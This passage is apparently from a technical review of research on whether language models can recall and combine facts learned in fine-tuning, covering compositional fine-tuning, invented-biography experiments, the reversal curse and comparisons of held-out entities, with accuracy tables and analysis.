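For cities, much of the skill transferred between population and temperature decisions. If the model trained on population decisions still scored 0.95 on those, its average of 0.84 implies a score of about 0.73 on temperature. The same calculation gives about 0.81 on population for the model trained on temperature decisions.

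The evidence for restaurants is weaker. After training on distance decisions only, the average score across distance and price was 0.56, so any transfer to price was probably small. If the model had scored 0.74 on distance, it would have scored only 0.38 on price, which is worse than guessing. Its distance score was probably lower than 0.74, because its score on comparisons fell from 0.75 to 0.64 even though it had trained on comparisons of both attributes.

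Most of the errors came from negative preferences about the untrained attribute, such as "You don't like cold weather". Even a model that has learned which city is warmer can get these wrong if it responds to the word "cold" but not to the negation. Bursztyn and colleagues added 12 statements for each domain to the first phase of training, each restating a negative preference as a positive one. For example, not liking cold weather became liking warmer weather. Average scores rose in all four cases. On decisions with a negative preference alone, the relative improvement averaged 9% for cities and 15% for restaurants.

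The size of this effect is uncertain. In the version trained on distance decisions, the comparison score rose from 0.64 to 0.70 with the 12 statements. Statements about what people like should not improve comparisons of restaurants, so some of this rise was probably variation between training runs. Such variation could also explain part of the rise in the decision score from 0.56 to 0.65.

### Written reasoning in a larger model

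Bursztyn and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with written reasoning. They gave DaVinci, the largest GPT-3 model at 175 billion weights, a prompt with eight examples, each containing the relevant facts, then the comparison, then the decision. They tried the same prompt on Curie without fine-tuning it, and gave DaVinci a second prompt with eight examples that contained no reasoning.

| Model and method | Decisions about cities | Decisions about restaurants |
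|---|---|---|
| DaVinci, examples without reasoning | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.54 ± 0.09 |
| DaVinci, examples with written reasoning | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| Curie, examples with written reasoning | 0.50 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.06 |
| Curie, fine-tuned on facts, comparisons and decisions | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |

Written reasoning raised DaVinci's score on cities from 0.83 to 0.98. DaVinci must have stored enough information about the cities to answer nearly every question, but it often failed to use that information when it answered directly. Written reasoning did not help Curie, which scored at chance, but fine-tuning brought Curie close to DaVinci's best score without written reasoning.

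The restaurant scores are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because DaVinci's overall score of 0.55 reflects missing facts. The distances were random numbers it had never seen, and its prompt included only those in the eight examples, so it could not have worked out the rest by reasoning. It did slightly better on price, at up to 65%, perhaps because it could guess something from a restaurant's name. A better comparison would fine-tune Curie on the restaurant facts and then have it write out both values before choosing. Bursztyn and colleagues did not report such a test, so their results don't show how much written reasoning could have reduced the remaining 26% error on restaurants.

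They also applied compositional fine-tuning to judging whether a sentence about a well-known athlete is plausible, which depends on the athlete's sport and the sport the action belongs to. They trained Curie on 390 statements about athletes, 182 about actions and half of the questions, then tested it on the other half. It scored 95.83%, and 95.57% when they swapped the halves. This is a weaker test than the one on restaurants, because pretraining covers famous athletes and because they split the data by question, so the same athlete could appear in both halves.

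### How far the restaurant result can be trusted

The main gap in the experiment is that Bursztyn and colleagues did not report recall accuracy. If the best restaurant model remembered every price and distance, a comparison score of 0.75 would mean it used the values in half of the pairs and guessed on the rest. If it remembered only 71% of them, perfect comparison should produce the same score, by the simple formula for imperfect recall.

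The models may well have forgotten facts about the held-out restaurants during the second phase of training, which never mentions those restaurants and is long enough to change the weights a good deal. The version with facts and decisions scored 0.55 on decisions, which could mean that it failed to use its facts or that it had forgotten more of them than the other versions had. Asking each version for the prices and distances after training would have distinguished between these explanations.

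Rough knowledge also produces a higher score when the values are far apart, as Lehmann and colleagues point out. Suppose the restaurants' distances were spread evenly from 0 to 10 miles, and a model had learned only whether each restaurant was within 5 miles. With no minimum gap, half of all pairs would fall on opposite sides of the 5-mile line. The model would get these right and guess on the others, for a score of 75%. With a minimum gap of 3 miles, about 84% of pairs would fall on opposite sides, and the score would be about 92%. The best restaurant model could therefore have reached 0.75 even if it had learned the distances only roughly.

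A difference of 22 points over 1,600 questions is too large to be due to sampling chance, even though the questions reuse the same 168 restaurants. Smaller differences are less certain. Bursztyn and colleagues report no repeated runs with other choices of training restaurants, and the comparison score of 0.66 for facts and comparisons has a spread of 0.13 across wordings. With 200 examples per wording, random sampling alone would produce a spread of only about 0.03, so the model must have done well on some wordings and not much better than chance on others.

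The experiment also covers only one model, Curie, two kinds of entity and a fixed set of sentence patterns. Nobody can repeat it exactly. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that Curie would be unavailable from January 4, 2024, and that customers with fine-tuned versions would have to fine-tune a replacement.

### An earlier experiment that checked what the model knew

Two years earlier, Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020) asked a related question in *Leap-Of-Thought* and included the check that the restaurant experiment lacks. They trained RoBERTa, an earlier language model, to judge whether statements were true. For example, the prompt for "A whale has a belly button" stated that mammals have belly buttons but not that whales are mammals, so the model had to supply that fact from its weights and combine it with the rule in the prompt.

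The model was trained on 30,906 examples and tested on 1,289 others about different things. Half of the training examples omitted statements about categories, such as whales being mammals. Without these omissions, the model learned to answer "false" whenever the necessary statement was missing. It scored 65.2% when the prompt didn't include the rule, 88.8% when it included only the rule, and 99.7% when it also stated the category.

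Talmor and colleagues then asked the model about the categories separately. When all its beliefs about them were correct, it got 99.7% of the original questions right. When some were wrong, it got 70.0% right, and when all were wrong, 13.0%. The last figure is strong evidence that the model was using its beliefs, because a model that ignored them would have scored nearer to 50%. Adding correct statements to the prompt where the model's beliefs were wrong raised its overall score from 88.8% to 98.3%. So nearly all of its errors came from wrong beliefs rather than from failing to use correct ones.

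A second version of the test used invented properties, such as belonging to "group-1", so the model could not have learned the answer beforehand. Some rules required a comparison, for instance whether an animal was bigger than a horse. The model scored 76.9% overall and 95.0% when its beliefs all supported the right answer.

Talmor and colleagues also tested the model on a task close to making a decision. The prompt gave the size of animal that a person named Chen wanted to buy and excluded fish, and the model had to judge whether Chen would like to buy a particular animal. It answered 91.6% correctly over 24 pairs of animals. It had been trained on questions about real-world facts and questions about rules in the prompt, but not on any that needed both.

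These results show that a language model can learn to use stored facts reliably, but the conditions were easier than in the restaurant experiment. The model had learned the facts in pretraining, as with the cities, and the prompt supplied the other half of the information it needed. To compare two restaurants, the model must retrieve two values, each learned from a single sentence in fine-tuning.

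### Evidence from newer models

Nobody seems to have directly replicated the restaurant experiment on a current model. Several later studies test parts of it, and they agree that fine-tuned facts are harder for models to use than to state. *From Style to Facts* (2025) found that models were generally poor at using such facts in multi-step reasoning, even when they could answer direct questions about them.

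The study closest in design is *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, by Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025). They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions and comparisons about some of them and tested it on others. The model wrote out both facts before comparing them, so the experiment did not test whether it could answer directly. When they built one of the fine-tuning tasks from people whose facts the model had not already learned, the model's accuracy on the test people fell, most of all on that task. Compositional fine-tuning may avoid some of this harm by teaching the facts first. The versions trained on restaurant comparisons without the facts lacked this protection, because every training answer about price or distance was new to them.

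Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, offer a possible explanation for the difference between cities and restaurants. They take an attribute the model learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and assign an arbitrary animal to each continent. They then fine-tune the model on the animals for some places, presented as emblems in a novel, without mentioning continents. If Paris has a crab, the model should also give a crab for Munich, whose emblem was not in the training data. As with the held-out cities, it can do this only by connecting the question to knowledge from pretraining.

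The experiments covered eleven models with between 2 and 27 billion weights, and 70 kinds of fact. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on held-out entities varied greatly with the kind of fact. The best predictor of success was how accurately a linear classifier could read the original fact from the model's internal representation of the name. The classifier used a version of each representation reduced to 16 numbers, z, and assigned probabilities softmax(Wz + b) to the possible answers, with weights W and b learned from other names. For each model, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and success on held-out entities was between 0.87 and 0.92.

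Recall accuracy was a worse predictor. When Mehri and Schütze controlled for it, along with the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the names occurred in pretraining text, the correlation was still between 0.70 and 0.82. They call a fact "inert" when a model can state it but cannot build on it in a new task. By this account, Curie's knowledge of cities might have been easy to read from their names, while the restaurant facts, each taught in a single short sentence, might have been partly inert. This is a guess, because all of Mehri and Schütze's facts came from pretraining and none of their tasks required comparing two values.

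## Whether a learned fact can be recalled in a new wording

A model must be able to recall a fact in a new wording before it can use that fact in a comparison. If it can give Lisbon's temperature only by completing the sentence it was trained on, it cannot use the figure to compare Lisbon with another city, because the comparison is worded differently.

### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li built a set of biographies that several later studies have adapted. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major subject and employer, chosen independently at random. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, follows from the employer. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence uses one of about 50 templates for its attribute. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then says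 she spent her early years in Princeton, NJ.

A small model (124 million weights) was trained from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" It was then tested on the same six questions about the held-out half, and only exact answers counted as correct. The results depended heavily on how the biographies presented the facts.

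| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded but in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% average overstates what the model could recall from a single fixed biography. It got 33% of birth dates right, probably because the date always came directly after the name. Always answering "New York" would score 13.7% on the city of work. The birth dates and the New York guess would together account for about 7.8 of the 9.7 points.

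Poor memorisation does not explain the failure on held-out people. The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, and with full fine-tuning it also answered nearly all the training questions correctly. A model with 682 million weights that saw every biography 1,350 times did no better.

### What the fact is attached to

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by where in the text the model first has the information. They fed biographies to the trained models and fitted a linear classifier to the internal state just before each attribute, to see which of the six attributes it could already predict. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier's accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the word immediately before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, as if a birth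 date of October 2, 1996 and a degree from MIT implied a job at Meta. A question supplies the name without the rest of the biography, so this kind of memory doesn't help the model answer it.

With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the first one appeared in the text, so the model had attached them to the name. A second classifier, given only the name, was accurate for roughly the same attributes and training sets as the fine-tuned model.

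Repeating the person's full name in every sentence also helps. When a single fixed biography used the full name instead of pronouns, the classifier's accuracy on the birth city at the earliest position rose from 5.9% to 52.1%. Bursztyn and colleagues used separate sentences about a named entity for their city and restaurant facts, so this problem probably affected those facts less than it would a biography full of pronouns.

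In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how recall developed during training. They used similar biographies but reserved some sentence templates for testing, choosing different ones for each person, so a good score required recall in a new wording. The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute value was. Its performance then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It began to learn which values belonged to whom only after this plateau.

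The plateau is the lowest average loss a model can reach without knowing anything about individuals. If value v occurs with probability p(v), this loss is −Σ p(v) log p(v). For 200 equally common birth cities, it is log 200, or about 5.3.

During the plateau, the model was learning which words to attend to. To recall a birth city, it has to use its attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, to carry information from the name to the position where it predicts the city. Until these layers attend to the name, the training update from a wrong prediction mostly changes how the model handles irrelevant words and does little to store the right city with the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns supplied from one that had already passed the plateau, and found that the new model had no plateau.

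This suggests that each fact is specific to one person, but the model retrieves facts about different people through a shared mechanism. Consistent with this, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the stored facts about earlier ones, so a model can lose facts even after it has learned how to retrieve them.

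### Recalling part of a value

A model may recall a whole value but not the part that a question needs. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned models to give only the year of birth, again training on half of the people and testing on the rest. Models that could give a full date such as "October 2, 1996" often failed when asked for the year alone. The biographies always gave the month and day first, even when their sentences were shuffled, so the models had learned to produce the year after them.

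Recall can also depend on the order in which the training text gives two related attributes. When the biographies always named the employer before the city of work, a model could give both in that order but did much worse when asked for the city first. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, it could answer almost perfectly in either order.

To compare two people's birth years directly, the model would need to recall both years before it had written either date. Temperatures should be easier in this respect, because the leading digits come first in the figure and are enough to decide most comparisons.

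### From the attributes back to the name

All the questions so far give a name and ask for an attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried the opposite, which they call inverse search. The easiest version gave all six attributes and asked only for the person's first name. Models trained on these questions for half of the people scored close to zero on the other half, no matter how varied the biographies were. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some attributes before the name.

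In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in larger pretrained models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", putting the name first for some people and the description first for others. The table gives the scores of the largest version.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
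|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When prompted with a description that had appeared only after the name in training, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Training on other people's facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such facts are reversible, did not help. Models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in retrieving it from the weights.

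Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The actual gap is larger, because the second test used only the 1,573 pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in its training data.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, a controlled study from 2026, attributes the problem to left-to-right prediction rather than a failure to understand inverse relations. In the study, training on both orders largely removed the difference between them. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already used this remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, training on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping the words of each name in their normal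 order.

Models trained in the ordinary way still show the reversal curse. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that they score near 0% on four sets of reversed facts. In one of these, the model saw 20 kinds of relation among 1,000 entities, almost all in both directions. It could not reverse the 200 facts that appeared in only one direction.

Hiding words during training gave much better results. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried BERT-Large, an older model that learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides. They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model, on sentences preceded by a copy with words missing. On facts about invented celebrities, BERT-Large scored 86.4% in the reverse direction and Gemma scored 45.0%. Both fell to 0% if the gaps never included the name the reversed question asked for, so the models still needed practice at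 predicting that name from the rest of the fact.

Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries, although they could not rule out a more complicated link between the two. The models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably distinguish a reversed pair from certain other pairs of facts.

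In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduce the reversal curse without training on reversed facts. They add sentences to the training data that link a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A pretrained model with 1 billion weights then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when it trained on the forward facts alone.

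They also prove that the method works in a one-layer transformer, under some assumptions. A simplified version with one couple shows the idea. Suppose the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, which gives the link from Alice to Bob a strength of 1, and let x be the strength of the untrained link from Bob to Alice. Among solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of the size of the table of links. Without the extra sentences, the norm is 1 + x, so the smallest solution has x = 0 and the model learns nothing about the reverse. The extra sentences add links of strength 1 from each name to itself, and the norm becomes

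√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|).

This is 2.24 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, so the smallest solution now includes the reverse link. The full proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". Pretraining may produce something close to this for common relations, but not necessarily for every relation.

The reversal curse may also depend partly on left-to-right training. *DiffER* (2026) notes that most explanations of the curse are based on left-to-right models, so it is unclear whether other kinds of language model share the underlying weakness.

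To compare two cities' temperatures, the model only has to recall each temperature from the city's name, which is the order used in the training sentences. The reversal curse would matter if the temperature came first in those sentences, or if the model had to name the city that averages 17.5C.

The reversal curse also affects comparisons that a model learns directly as facts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal may need a different relation as well as a different order. For example, the reverse of "Lisbon is warmer than London" is "London is colder than Lisbon". One of Coda-Forno and colleagues' datasets consists of such comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to supply "femp" when the sentence started from "glon". Ordinary training scored near 0%,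 while the two methods with hidden words scored 60.2% for BERT-Large and 16.7% for Gemma. Choosing between two names in the question would be easier than producing the missing one, but the result is still a reason to include both directions in training comparisons, as Bursztyn and colleagues did.

### Wordings that never appear in training

In their main experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the model on the facts first and the questions afterwards. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even though each person's biography appeared in only one wording. Learning to answer questions while still learning the facts can therefore partly make up for a lack of rewording.

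*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* separates the two kinds of learning more cleanly. In the first stage, one model saw 1,000 invented capitals in five wordings: a statement, a label with a colon, a question, a dialogue and an instruction. Another model saw the same capitals only in statements. In the second stage, both models trained on the same 1,000 new capitals, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". The researchers then asked for 300 of the new capitals using the original statement and seven held-out wordings.

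| Request | First stage used statements only | First stage used five wordings |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

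Both models had learned the new capitals equally well (first row). Changing "is" to a colon made the statement-only model fail, while the other model remained almost perfect. The statement-only model still scored 0.0% on "- Capital of X:" after four times as much training on the new capitals.

Recall depended most on how the request ended. The researchers tested the statement-only model on 15 requests that were more or less similar to the training sentence and shared at least its final token. Average recall was 2% when requests shared only the last token, 42% for the last two, 59% for the last three and 97% for the last four. Changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised recall from 0.0% to 94.8%.

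The first stage made capitals learned later easier to retrieve even when it had taught currencies or wrong capitals, so its benefit did not depend on the particular facts. On the two requests that start with "The capital of" or "- Capital of" and end in a colon, the statement-only model averaged 1.2%. A model whose first stage had taught currencies averaged 94.4%, and one whose first stage had taught wrong capitals averaged 68.1%.

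The researchers also made the statement-only model succeed without further training. They took its internal state at the last token of "The capital of X is" and inserted it at the last token of "- Capital of X:". This raised recall from 0.0% to 96.3%. A state from a request about a different country worked nearly as well (95.1%), as did one from a request about a currency (94.6%). Inserting the state from the failing request into the successful one reduced recall from 99.7% to 2.3%. These results are strong evidence that the model had stored the capitals and that the end of the request determined whether it could retrieve them.

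In another experiment, they altered this state while the model was learning the new capitals, moving it towards the states that other wordings produce. They kept the training sentences the same and tested the model without the alteration. Recall on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, while a random alteration of the same size gave 10.0%. How a model processes a sentence while learning a fact can therefore affect which requests will retrieve it later.

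Most of this evidence comes from Pythia-410M, a small model, and the effect depends on pretraining. The statement-only version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on "- Capital of X:", while those of Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B scored 4.0% and 4.8%. Current models are trained on far more varied text, and usually extensively on questions, so a change of punctuation may affect them much less.

### A way of access that carries over to other entities

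The requests for capitals always named the attribute. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts in which the model must infer the attribute from examples. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," the model has to infer that the attribute is the country and then recall "Greece".

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on artificial sequences about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. A long run of filler tokens separated each subject from its attribute, and the patterns in the filler indicated which attribute came next, much as the words "is located in" indicate that a place will follow. The model learned to recall the attributes from these sequences, but its accuracy was close to zero when the filler was removed and only a list of examples indicated the attribute.

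Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on such lists using half of the subjects. It learned to complete lists for the other half too, although it had seen their attributes only in the original sequences. This also worked when the fine-tuning lists contained a few filler tokens and the test lists had none, so the two formats did not have to match exactly.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning changed how the model retrieved its facts but left the stored links between subjects and attributes in place. In a simpler one-layer model, they identified two attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to use. One head finds the subject and rules out attributes that belong to other subjects. The other selects all values of the requested type, such as all countries. For the Parthenon, only Greece meets both conditions. After pretraining, the second head relied on a token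 that named the attribute, but after fine-tuning it used the example answers instead.

The method works for held-out subjects only if fine-tuning covers enough of the possible values. The second head has to learn that Canada and Italy are both countries, and it cannot recognise a type from values it has never seen in such a list. Accuracy on held-out subjects rose as the fine-tuning subjects' attributes covered more values, even with the number of those subjects fixed at 32 or 64. This is encouraging for comparisons because it shows that a model can learn a new use of its facts from some entities and apply it to others. But the new use was still recall of a single fact, and the model was far smaller than any released language model.

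### What rewording does and does not buy

A model can recall some facts in a new wording without having seen those facts reworded in training. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the varied examples probably need to resemble the facts the model should recall.

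This may be why pretrained models can often answer questions about obscure people whom few texts describe. It also means that a model fine-tuned on one sentence per fact, as in the restaurant experiment, may still be able to use those facts, because it may already have learned from other text how to attach facts to names.

Training on reworded facts helps less when the rewordings leave out the feature needed to answer the new request. In the experiment on capitals, the researchers presented 5% of the new facts in the five wordings and tested the others on "- Capital of X:", where recall was 38.1%. When they used paraphrased statements for that 5% instead, recall was 0.3%, because the paraphrases had taught the model almost nothing about responding to a label with a colon.

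Training on paraphrases that keep the same order does not remove the reversal curse either. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on 30 such paraphrases of each fact, and it still could not recall the facts in reverse order.

Models that learned from five reworded and shuffled biographies could recall nearly every major subject, but even they scored close to chance when they compared those subjects directly.

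## Comparison experiments with invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li ran the strictest test of comparison between held-out entities, because they controlled all of their models' training data. They used the models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, which could give a held-out person's birth date almost every time and their major 98% of the time. But when the models had to answer directly which of two people had the higher-ranked major, their accuracy was little better than chance. They did much better at comparing birth months, but only after training on questions about tens of thousands of people.

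### The questions

One yes-or-no question is whether Anya Briar Forger was born in a later month of the year than Sabrina Eugeo Zuberg. Another is whether Anya's major is "luckier" than Sabrina's, based on scores from 0 to 99 that Allen-Zhu and Li assigned to the 100 majors. Computer Science scores 0, Communications 28 and Music 99. A harder version requires the difference between the two values, which is −71 for Communications and Music.

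Allen-Zhu and Li also asked classification questions, which involve only one person. For birth months, they asked whether the month is even, what its number is, or what remainder that number leaves when divided by 6. For majors, they asked for the luckiness score or its remainder when divided by 5 or 20. A model that fails at these questions has trouble using even a single fact.

The models had more to learn than Curie did in the restaurant experiment. Before fine-tuning, they had been trained only on biographies, which never state that October comes after September or that Music is lucky, so fine-tuning had to teach them the order of the values as well as the meaning of the question. But they also had far more examples to learn from. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about 2,500 to 50,000 people and tested them on questions about 50,000 others. Fine-tuning apparently ran for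 50,000 steps of 48 sequences in every case, so using fewer people meant more repetition but the same amount of training.

### Direct answers

The table shows accuracy on held-out people when the models were trained to answer directly. The chance level for each comparison is the accuracy of always answering no.

| People in training | Later birth month (chance 54.2%) | Luckier major (chance 50.5%) | Even birth month (chance 50.0%) |
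|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 53.7% | not reported | 60.4% |
| 5,000 | 59.2% | not reported | 67.3% |
| 10,000 | 65.4% | 52.5% | 75.9% |
| 25,000 | 75.6% | 52.2% | 86.4% |
| 50,000 | 85.6% | 53.9% | 95.3% |

A model that recalled 98% of the majors and used them reliably would get about 98% of the comparisons of majors right. The observed accuracy of 53.9% implies that the model used both majors in only about 7% of the pairs where it could recall them. The same calculation gives about 69% for birth months.

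The model had not learned to use even the rough distinction of which half of the list each major was in. As with the restaurant distances, that distinction alone would give about 75% accuracy, so the difficulty of comparing majors with similar scores cannot explain the low figure.

The model did much better on months, but it needed a surprising amount of data. Someone who already knew everyone's birth month would need about 12 examples to learn which months count as even, and at most 144 to learn how every ordered pair of months compares. The model needed questions about 10,000 people to reach 75.9% on the even-month task, and questions about 50,000 people to reach 85.6% on comparisons.

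One reason may be that a model can fit the training answers by memorising a score for each person, like the warmth scores for cities, which would not help with held-out people. Allen-Zhu and Li note that accuracy on the training people can easily reach 100%. Memorising scores becomes harder as the number of training people grows, while a rule based on the 12 months stays the same size. This would explain why accuracy on held-out people rises with the number of training people even though the amount of training is fixed, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not test this explanation.

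### Why the number of possible values matters

There are 144 ordered pairs of months and 10,000 ordered pairs of majors, so a model has far more to learn about majors. Each major also has fewer examples, with 500 people per major in a set of 50,000, compared with about 4,170 per birth month.

This thinner coverage explains some of the difference. With 5,000 training people, or about 420 per month, the model was only 5 points above chance on months. With 500 people per major, it was 3.4 points above chance on majors.

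In a larger experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 5 million people, varied the wording of their biographies almost without limit, and trained a model about 5.5 times as large. They then fine-tuned it on questions about up to 2.5 million people. The experiment compared majors and also days of the month, which have 28 possible values in these biographies.

| People in training | Later day of the month, answered directly | Luckier major, answered directly | Luckier major, with both majors written out first |
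|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 66.7% | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| 100,000 | 69.2% | 52.2% | 68.4% |
| 250,000 | 74.6% | 52.8% | 72.9% |
| 500,000 | 75.0% | 56.1% | 81.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 82.3% | 63.8% | 85.1% |
| 2,500,000 | 87.0% | 69.7% | 94.4% |

With 2.5 million training samples, the model reached 69.7% accuracy on the direct comparison of majors, 19 points above chance. Most of the improvement came after 500,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this result as barely better than guessing, but that description better fits the harder question about the difference between two luckiness scores, where the model got 1.2% right and chance was 1.0%.

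Coverage does not fully explain these results. With 2.5 million people, the larger model had 25,000 examples of each major and scored 69.7%, while the smaller model scored 75.6% on months with only about 2,080 people per month. Scores for days of the month fall between those for months and majors, as their number of values would suggest, but the models also recalled days less reliably than months.

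On the classification questions, accuracy also depended on how the answers grouped the values. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy when it answered directly.

| Question about one person | Chance | 10,000 people | 25,000 people | 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the birth month | 8.3% | 91.6% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| Remainder after dividing it by 6 | 16.7% | 76.4% | 91.9% | 98.2% |
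| Whether it is even | 50.0% | 75.9% | 86.4% | 95.3% |
| Luckiness score of the major | 1.0% | 30.1% | 79.3% | 91.7% |
| Remainder after dividing it by 20 | 5.0% | 9.6% | 22.6% | 33.4% |
| Remainder after dividing it by 5 | 20.0% | 23.6% | 24.6% | 31.6% |

After training on 50,000 people, a model gave the correct luckiness score for a held-out person's major 91.7% of the time. A model trained to give the score's remainder after division by 5 was right only 31.6% of the time, even though there were 5 possible answers instead of 100.

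Allen-Zhu and Li regard giving a major's score as a kind of rephrasing. Each score belongs to only one major, so a model can retrieve the major as before and replace its name with a number. But twenty unrelated majors share a remainder of 3, so the model has to learn to treat them alike.

The training answers also carry less information when they group values together. Someone's luckiness score identifies one major out of 100, which provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The score's remainder after division by 5 leaves 20 possible majors and provides about 2.3 bits. The answer to a comparison provides at most one bit and depends on two people, so it gives the network little guidance about which stored fact to use. This is a plausible reason comparisons of majors are so hard to learn, but no experiment has isolated it.

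Mehri and Schütze gave every continent its own animal in their emblem experiments, so their models had to rename stored answers but never group them. A fact that is easy to build on in that task could still be hard to use in a comparison.

### What writing the attributes out shows

In another version of the experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added the relevant attributes before the answer in a random half of the training examples. For a comparison of birth months, the model would write "October; September. No." At test time, a special token signalled whether to write the attributes first or answer directly. The table shows the accuracy of models trained this way on 50,000 people.

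| Question | With the attributes written first | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Later birth month | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| Luckier major | 99.6% | 55.0% |
| Difference between the luckiness scores | 98.4% | 1.2% |

The same model weights produced both scores in each row. The model that got 55.0% of the direct comparisons of majors right could therefore retrieve the majors, rank them and interpret the question, but it had difficulty using the majors without writing them down. This is the study's strongest evidence because it rules out the possibility that fine-tuning had failed to teach the arbitrary luckiness order.

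Written examples in training barely improved direct answers about majors, where accuracy was 55.0% with them and 53.9% without. They helped somewhat with questions about whether a birth month was even, raising accuracy from 95.3% to 97.5% with 50,000 people in the training set and from 60.4% to 65.2% with 2,500. Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that such examples do not improve direct answers is accurate for majors but slightly too strong for birth months.

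The benefit of writing the attributes did not come from having more tokens to compute with. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models to produce a string of meaningless "dot" tokens before the answer, and saw no noticeable change. They also found no difference when the model answered in a full sentence.

The written attributes also show how well each model still recalled the facts after fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on few people had much worse recall than the original models, whose recall was near-perfect. The next table gives the accuracy expected on birth-month comparisons from these recall scores, using the formula for imperfect recall and a chance level of 54.2%.

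| People in training | Recall of each month when written out | Expected accuracy | Accuracy with months written first | Accuracy of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 44.2% | 63.1% | 65.4% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 63.6% | 72.7% | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| 10,000 | 82.7% | 85.5% | 87.7% | 67.0% |
| 25,000 | 95.4% | 95.9% | 96.7% | 75.8% |
| 50,000 | 98.5% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 86.7% |

With 2,500 people, poor recall accounts for most of the errors in direct answers, and the model was only 3.5 points below the expected accuracy. With 10,000 people, it could recall most months but fell 18.5 points short, so its main problem was now using them. The gap narrowed to 11.9 points with 50,000 people. Direct accuracy therefore rose with more people in the training data because the model got better both at recalling months and at using the ones it could recall.

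As a further control, Allen-Zhu and Li first fine-tuned the model to answer questions about single facts, such as a person's birth date, and only then trained it on comparisons. With 50,000 people, this extra step changed the score on majors from 53.9% to 53.6% and the score on months from 85.6% to 88.6%. They conclude that better recall makes little difference to later comparisons.

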